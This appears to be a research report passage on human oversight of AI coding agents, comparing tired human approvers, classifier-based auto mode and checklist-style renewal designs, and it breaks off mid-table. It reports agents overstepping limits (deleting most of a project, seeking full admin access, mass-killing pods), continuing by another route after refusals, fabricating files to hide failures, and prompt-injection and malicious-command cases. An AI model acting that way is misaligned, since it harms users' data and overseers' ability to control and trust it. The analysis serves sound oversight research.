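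Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

Users who stop answering prompts may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

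That seems a fair description of how people work, but it is weaker evidence about safety. People interrupted most often to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something nobody can restore.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Cockpit observers couldn't measure how often a check exposes a wrong setting, because wrong settings are so rare. Anthropic solved this problem in the study it published in August by planting a test item that was harmless but wrong, to see whether the checker noticed it.

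The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

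The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

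| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone. If the two had missed commands for unrelated reasons, the testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise, and the same kind of shared cause explains why a third cockpit check adds so little.

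Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The fall is what one would expect if the prompts wore people down, but it doesn't prove that they did. Anthropic says only that the planted command appeared "partway through each session" and doesn't say whether the timing was random. If the command appeared after a set number of minutes, for example, the testers who clicked fastest would have answered the most prompts by then, and the 5% might describe people who had been careless from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group.

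### How far to trust the 13.6%

The sample is large, so chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger doubts are about who the testers were and what they had at stake.

None of the testers was working on their own code, so they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study environment mattered. This would make them less careful than a developer who knows which database holds the customers' records and would suffer if it disappeared. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful, and there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

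The testers' skills are also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but developers in the chart caption. Someone who can't read shell commands may look at a dangerous one and still approve it. The recorded clicks don't show whether a tester approved a command for this reason or without looking at it.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean either that about one person in seven is reliably vigilant or that everyone catches roughly one dangerous command in seven. An employer could solve the problem by choosing reviewers carefully only in the first case. Giving each person several planted commands would have distinguished the two possibilities.

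Some testers may have refused the dangerous command without noticing the danger. Real users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers did the same, the 5% refusal rate for the dangerous command late in a session was barely higher than the rate for harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused or the classifier blocked ordinary commands in this study. In Anthropic's March tests on employees' real work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it didn't catch dangerous actions simply by blocking everything.

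Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which probably favors a classifier built to find them. The comparison between people and the classifier is therefore less reliable than the finding that people missed most of the commands. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many of them as these testers did, they would still approve more than half.

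Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, at the level of deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one group than in the other.

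### When the prompt hides the danger

Zhong and colleagues used public reports instead of Anthropic's data. They collected 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying, damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let agents do so. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover from the harm.

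Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. These users are more like the Gulfstream crew at Bedford, who had stopped running checklists, than a pilot who answers "set" without looking. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

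In 31 reports, with a few counted in both groups, the prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever is in that file. An ordinary build command can run a malicious component that reads the user's passwords. Paying more attention to these prompts would not have helped, because they don't show what the command will do in the way a flap gauge shows a pilot where the flaps are.

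Public reports can't show how often any of this happens, since people rarely write about the times a prompt saved their files. Zhong and colleagues also have a product to promote, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. Still, their reports show that a person can miss a dangerous command for at least three reasons. They may never see a prompt, they may not read it, or they may read it but be unable to tell what it means.

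### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
- 20.6% said they approve by default
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time

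One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that," the interviewee said, "I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

Nearly half of the survey respondents believe they read carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command. These are different groups, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how carefully they read. But people are poor judges of their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more of their respondents grow careless than admit it. The respondents were also volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media.

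More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it requires users to notice what kind of request they are seeing, which they tend to stop doing when the prompts all look alike. Most people in Anthropic's experiment didn't stop at the planted command, although it should have been the kind of request that made them do so.

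Refusing a command doesn't always stop an agent either, because agents often look for another way when one is blocked. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. An alternative may be safe, but a user who meant to rule out the whole approach has no clear way to say so.

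Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A user who has clicked "yes" 40 times may be tired or in a hurry. If the software turns those clicks into a standing permission, it may automatically approve later actions because of a lapse of attention.

### Review by classifier becomes the default

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. By March 2026 it had introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another mode. In October the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps. The current manual lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

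As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode allows some actions without review, including edits to files inside the project. Others, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision.

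With the second stage, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions instead of 8.5%, but it missed 17% of real overreaching actions instead of 6.6%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. Tired users make a similar trade-off, but with far worse results.

An automated first check could give people much more reason to look closely at the actions they still review. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find that nearly one in five was dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. In practice, the agent usually responds to a block by finding another way, so users see only some of these cases. They go back to approving actions themselves if the classifier blocks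 three in a row or 20 in a session.

### What the classifier misses

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

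In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written with clear goals but unclear limits. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached auto mode's classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

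Those figures are from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Ji and colleagues also chose unusually ambiguous requests and didn't test people on them, so nobody knows whether a human reviewer would have done better. But their results show how much the 89% depended on the commands being clearly dangerous.

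Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constant human approval, but wants more independent confirmation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a software package whose instructions require the agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks normal but runs a malicious program, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions succeeded. That is encouraging, but a command whose effect is hidden from a person can also get past a classifier, and adding a second reviewer of either kind then helps little.

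Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it called auto mode no substitute for "careful human review" of them. Its manual suggests manual mode for sensitive work. But careful review is difficult in manual mode, which brings back the same stream of prompts. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. To follow the advice, a developer would probably do better to read the whole plan, or the finished change before it goes live, than to approve the commands one at a time.

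## Experiments that change how people approve AI actions

Users can control an AI agent by approving each action, setting rules before it starts, questioning its plan, or checking the finished work. Researchers tested all of these in experiments published in 2026, along with prompts that explain more about the action. Most of the experiments were small and lasted an hour or less, so they can compare formats but provide little evidence about how people behave after months of using one.

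### Standing rules and the trouble with "ask"

A standing rule is a permission a user sets once for a whole category of actions. In theory, it settles the decision before the user gets tired or distracted. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands.

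The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

Some participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. Others decided on only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, because an AI model had already let the other eight through. The rest set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

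| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules and model review was about 14 points, but less certain.

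The rules did badly mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision. Those rules sent 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach back to the participants as prompts, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with strong objections could choose "never", so those who still saw prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That could explain part of the 67% approval rate, but not the lower protection overall, because the 40% already includes everything that "never" blocked. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask them why they approved. Participants saw 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

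Choosing "ask" was understandable because participants couldn't know in advance that both actions involving private information would be overreach. "Never" would have blocked both without interfering with the tasks, but in other categories it also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The four categories were very broad, and a narrower rule, such as "never spend more than $50," might have been easier to commit to.

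Yan added the last participants only to the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among people who joined earlier. A more serious problem is that some of the overreach was harmless. Of the people who decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may simply have wanted it to make that call.

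### Prompts that explain the consequence

An approval prompt that shows only the latest step can also hide the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine.

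They assigned 80 volunteers to four prompt formats, 20 people to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| The description and exact command details | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
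| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The consequence format connected those facts in one statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and left the reader to judge whether this broke the instructions. It may have helped more than the log did, but the adjusted difference could plausibly be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either format.

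The consequence statements in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89% of violations. A reviewer who reads a clear statement that leaves out a violation might well be more reassured than one who reads a vague prompt.

Reading the explanation also takes longer. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. The volunteers had only 12 prompts to read and found something wrong with many of them. A developer who almost never finds anything wrong would be much more tempted to skip the explanation.

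### Why people caught more when bad actions were common

People in Yan's study who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differed in session length, the kind of action and how often bad actions appeared.

Yan's participants made 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired. Some of Anthropic's testers answered far more prompts, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the gap, because even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

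The stakes don't explain much either, because participants in both studies had nothing real to lose. But the actions in Yan's study were easier to judge, since anyone can see that an assistant doesn't need to read private messages to plan a trip. A person needs some technical knowledge to see what a shell command will do.

Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's study, at 7 in every 18 prompts, and participants soon learned that the assistant overstepped. Anthropic's testers each saw a single planted command among harmless ones. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

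Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It distinguishes between how well people can tell bad items from good ones and how readily they refuse items. When bad items are rare, people usually become less ready to refuse anything.

In Yan's study, the people who decided every action refused 60% of the overreach and 6% of the required actions. The model predicts that if they had told the two apart just as well but refused only 3% of harmless actions, about as often as real Claude Code users refuse prompts, they would still have refused about 47% of the overreach. For that figure to fall to 13.6%, they would have had to refuse only about two harmless actions in 1,000.

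Reluctance to refuse therefore probably explains only part of the result. The testers were probably also worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The rarity of dangerous commands could contribute to this too, since people who never find a problem tend to stop looking. The calculation is approximate because the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands is unknown.

One comparison in Yan's study suggests that making bad actions more common doesn't always help. When the model had reviewed the actions first, people saw 10 prompts, 7 of which were overreach, but they blocked slightly less of the overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts. The difference could be chance, frequency may matter less once bad actions are already common, or people may have relaxed because a model had checked first.

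Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the frequency of bad actions on its own, which none of these experiments did. Catch rates from experiments in which a third or half of the actions are bad probably overstate what the same formats would achieve in ordinary use. The ranking of the formats could also change if the best one depends on careful reading.

### Questions people must answer first

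Designers can also make people do a short exercise, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, before they accept an AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two such exercises with 214 people, who reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

In the assumptions exercise, reviewers picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI seemed to have assumed. In the what-if exercise, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Some reviewers did both, and some did neither.

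Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance, by which they mean accepting faulty work. People who did this exercise had the lowest rate of overreliance, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the what-if exercise, which had the highest rate. The difference from doing no exercise was not significant, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

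A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is harder to interpret. In its results, people gave accurate feedback less often after the assumptions exercise than after no exercise, but they also did better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw scores. The researchers may have reversed the labels for right and wrong answers. If so, this analysis would favour the assumptions exercise.

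The exercises did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. Doing both brought no measurable benefit over the assumptions exercise alone and took more mental effort, yet participants rated the combination as the most helpful. According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise.

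There is better evidence for typed reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a university course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were flawed. One, for example, recommended a theory backed by made-up references.

The main comparison covered 129 students. Those who only accepted or rejected each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason adopted 41%. The students who wrote reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, so the requirement did not make them reject everything. Rejection was also not the easier choice, because they had to justify acceptances too.

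Many of the written reasons were superficial, so the requirement seems to have helped even when students didn't think very deeply. But the students gave reasons only once, for eight suggestions about their own work. A developer who has to justify 40 approvals a day might start typing "looks fine" by rote.

Tao and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people were more critical of AI suggestions when they had to wait for the suggestions or ask to see them. Ghosh and colleagues add that participants in that experiment tended to dislike the most effective designs. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of delays for agents' permission prompts.

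### More confidence without more accuracy

Users who check an agent's work only after it finishes need a way to find its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a log of its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

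In the first, people used the agent's normal display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

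For the final study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the normal display and linked each entry to the relevant part of the log. Each person judged four answers with the normal display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

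The new display did help people catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made their confidence less informative:

| Average confidence when people accepted an answer | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| The answer was wrong | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the normal display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so low confidence could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, they were about as sure of both. The study was very small, so the true change could be much smaller or larger.

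The new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had logged as complete, even if the log was wrong. On a Boeing 777, by contrast, a sensed checklist item turns green when the aircraft detects the setting. The display's tick can look just as reassuring, but it gives the user no independent evidence that the requirement was met.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it caused a visible failure. When defective code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed it. In Yan's study, too, people with standing rules let more overreach through but felt about as much in control as the others.

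### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. To judge an agent's work, a person has to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert. But an agent that does most of the work leaves the person with less practice, and its constant requests for approval wear down their attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which better automation leaves operators less prepared for the rare cases that need them.

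Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. A tired user tends to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work and train on it, their systems may learn to produce more plans like it, which would give users even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about attention. The evidence for lost skills comes mostly from people using AI to write, code or make decisions, and some of it is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the training loop is possible but don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

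Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption an approval rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from an approval. Employers could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.

Planted errors can at least show how much reviewers miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an employer could make reviewers look much better or worse by planting larger or smaller errors.

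Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert by making bad actions less rare. If one real action in 1,000 is dangerous and an employer adds a planted one for every 50 real actions, reviewers will see bad actions about 20 times as often. No published trial seems to have tested whether this helps them detect real dangers.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people should review fewer actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows that if reviewers tire, sending them every action can be less safe than sending only some. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has likewise argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

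Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they also recommend automated checks and limits on which actions need approval. But fewer prompts won't necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts did no better than those who saw 18. Someone who reviews only rare and difficult cases may also get too little practice to judge them well, as Bainbridge warned.

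The reply is stronger if most of the protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocked an action when it detected a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. They did 120 malicious runs with each of two small language models, and the software cut the number of runs where a forbidden action went through from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. No prompt format in their experiment with people came close to that reduction. The software also stopped four legitimate tasks from finishing with each model.

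That software depends on a complete record of what the agent has done. When the researchers removed part of the record, the software detected fewer violations and blocked more legitimate work. They suggest having a person review the cases it can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing, but they haven't tested how well people would judge these cases.

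## A renewal procedure for an autonomous AI system, built from cockpit formats

A permission prompt covers one action. When an agent works for weeks without a break, there is also the question of whether it should keep running at all. One way to leave that decision with people is renewal, where the agent's authority lapses unless a person periodically signs off on extending it. Renewals are more like normal checklists than permission prompts are, because they happen at regular intervals, cover the same items each time and nearly always end in "yes".

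In this invented example, a company's AI agent manages its servers. The agent installs updates, moves programs between machines, deletes old files and changes access permissions. The company wants the agent to stop safely unless a person renews its authority each day. The company first tries a bare prompt, "Continue? Yes/No", which appears on the duty engineer's screen every 24 hours. The agent keeps working while it waits for an answer.

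The engineer can click "Yes" without opening anything, and probably will after 200 uneventful days. The company can improve the prompt one feature at a time. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure like this one, so the evidence for each change comes from cockpits, hospitals and airports.

### A fixed trigger

If the 24 hours run from the last answer, the prompt appears at the same time the engineer answered the day before, which may be in the middle of a repair. The Detroit crew missed a taxi checklist that had no fixed cue, and Dismukes and Berman also saw crews start checklists at bad times. The company could instead schedule the renewal for the shift handover, when two engineers are already discussing the servers and neither has started another task.

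A change to the agent should also trigger a renewal, just as crews recalculate takeoff figures when their runway changes. If the agent has switched models or gained wider access since its last approval, that approval is poor evidence that it should continue.

A fixed trigger makes it likely that someone will deal with the renewal, but the engineers may soon be answering it while they chat. The extra renewals after a change should hold their attention better as long as they are rare. If the company updates the agent every few days, the engineers will click through these renewals out of habit.

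### A few critical items

On the Helios aircraft, the checklist response "set" stood for eight separate actions. The renewal prompt "Continue?" similarly covers everything the agent did in a day, so the engineer has nothing specific to check. A short list of items would fix that, and the company could choose them by asking what could do serious harm before the next renewal.

Two incidents inside Anthropic give an idea of what belongs on the list. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude reached for a role with full administrative control. In another session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode's classifier stopped it both times. The server agent's list might therefore have four items:

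- What access has the agent gained, or given to others, since the last renewal?
- What has it deleted that no backup covers?
- Which of its actions did the safety software block?
- What does it plan to do before the next renewal that nobody could undo?

A checklist can catch far more errors when it names the thing to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues in which a second nurse used a checklist that could reveal when a drug was meant for another patient. Nurses detected 15% of these errors when the list had no prompt to verify the patient's identity and 80% when it had one. The effect may be weaker for the engineers, who would see their prompt every day rather than in a simulation.

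The engineers would know four items by heart within a week, much as some 757 crews seem to have known their short checklist. The list would also tend to grow, because after each incident somebody would want to add the item that might have prevented it. The company could require that every new item replace an old one. It could also keep a larger pool of items and draw one at random each day, which would at least stop the engineers from reciting the list from memory.

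### Answers from a source the agent does not write

With the procedure so far, the engineer can still answer "fine" four times. The next version requires a status response, such as the number of accounts the agent can control, and leaves the box empty so that the engineer has to look up the answer.

The engineer also needs reliable evidence to check. An agent's summary leaves out any mistake the agent didn't notice, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, calls a system's autonomy verifiable only if people can check its success, policy compliance and important side effects using evidence outside the model's own account. It warns against just asking the model whether it thinks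 it succeeded.

For the server agent, that evidence could be the access log kept by the company that rents out the servers, as long as the agent cannot edit it. An agent with full administrative rights may be able to change the records of its conduct, which is a good reason to put access first on the list.

This change deals with vague answers like "set", but not with answers given from memory, like "eleven" at Madrid. If the agent controls 14 accounts every day, the engineers will type "14" from memory. The number of files deleted is better because it might be 1,208 one day and 954 the next. But an engineer who copies "954" into a box has only shown that the page was open. To judge the number, the engineer would need to know roughly what it should have been.

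### Taking machine-checked items off the list

If the company allows the agent to control at most 14 accounts, software can check the number in the log against that limit and refuse the renewal if it is exceeded. Software would do this more reliably than a person at the end of a night shift. The Boeing 777 handles its sensed checklist items in much the same way.

This change works against the previous one. If a person can read a value from a trustworthy source, a machine usually can too, so most of the status responses would disappear from the human list. The software would check the access limit and the backups. The engineer would keep the questions that call for judgement, such as whether anyone wanted the largest deletion and whether the blocked actions form a worrying pattern.

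The shorter list keeps engineers from spending attention on items that are almost always right, but it makes them depend on software that can fail silently, as the takeoff warning did at Detroit. The software should therefore treat a log it can't read as a failed check. Each day, the company could also give the software a record that breaks the limit and confirm that it flags it, as airlines came to test the takeoff warning before each departure.

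A screen that shows 20 green marks and two open questions can make the renewal look like a formality. The company could ask the two questions first, so that the engineers form a view before they see the green marks.

### A second engineer who answers separately

Both engineers are present at the handover, so the company could ask for two approvals. But the second answer adds little if the second engineer has seen the first one's "yes". At Madrid, the first officer's "eleven" similarly gave the captain less reason to look. In the next version, the engineers answer on separate screens, and neither sees the other's answers until both have finished. The agent continues only if both approve.

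Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Their policies often call for an independent double check, in which each nurse does the whole check without hints from the other. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, compared this method with a single check in a randomised trial. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed simulated drug rounds with errors planted among the doses, and each pair used both methods.

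Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses missed errors for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same error 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of the time, and together they would catch about 89%. Adding the second nurse cut misses by about a third instead of two-thirds. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to spot, the same common-cause problem that can make successive cockpit checks fail together.

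Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The results for the two groups were very different:

| | Single check | Independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
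| More experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |

The last column, calculated from the single-check rates, is rough because the two nurses in a pair may have differed in experience. The drop among the less experienced nurses could be chance. Still, they did better alone than the experienced nurses and gained nothing measurable from a partner, while the experienced nurses gained nearly as much as they would if the two checks were independent. A company therefore could not assume that two junior engineers are safer than one.

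The trial's results probably overstate how well both methods catch errors. The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, so they met errors far more often than they would on a ward, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. An independent double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

On real wards, nurses tend not to check independently. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes an earlier study of more than 5,100 drug administrations at a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them. Only about 1% of the checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. The reasons were partly practical. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain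 patient safety*, a study based on ward observation, one nurse asked why anyone should repeat the process when the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks for everything and let nurses decide when they need one. One piece of evidence comes from an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. That suggests the checks had little effect, though other improvements over the same period could have hidden a small harm from dropping them.

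ECRI is more favourable to double checks, provided hospitals use them selectively. It cites a simulation with emergency and critical care nurses in which a double check raised detection of a dosing error from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. Under both positions, a second person would still check only the cases that warrant it. For the server agent, that could mean asking a second engineer only about actions nobody could undo.

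Software can keep the two engineers' checks independent better than a ward policy can, because it can hide the first engineer's answer from the second. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, advises the second nurse to work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterward. The engineers would likewise each open the log themselves. They could still call "looks fine" across the desk, and either could check less carefully, trusting the other to do it properly.

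### Why adding reviewers is a slow way to improve

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If the server company's engineers did no better, and their misses were unrelated, two engineers would both miss a dangerous item 74.6% of the time (0.864 × 0.864), so together they would catch about 25%.

With *n* reviewers, the share caught is 1 − 0.864^*n*:

| Reviewers | Share caught |
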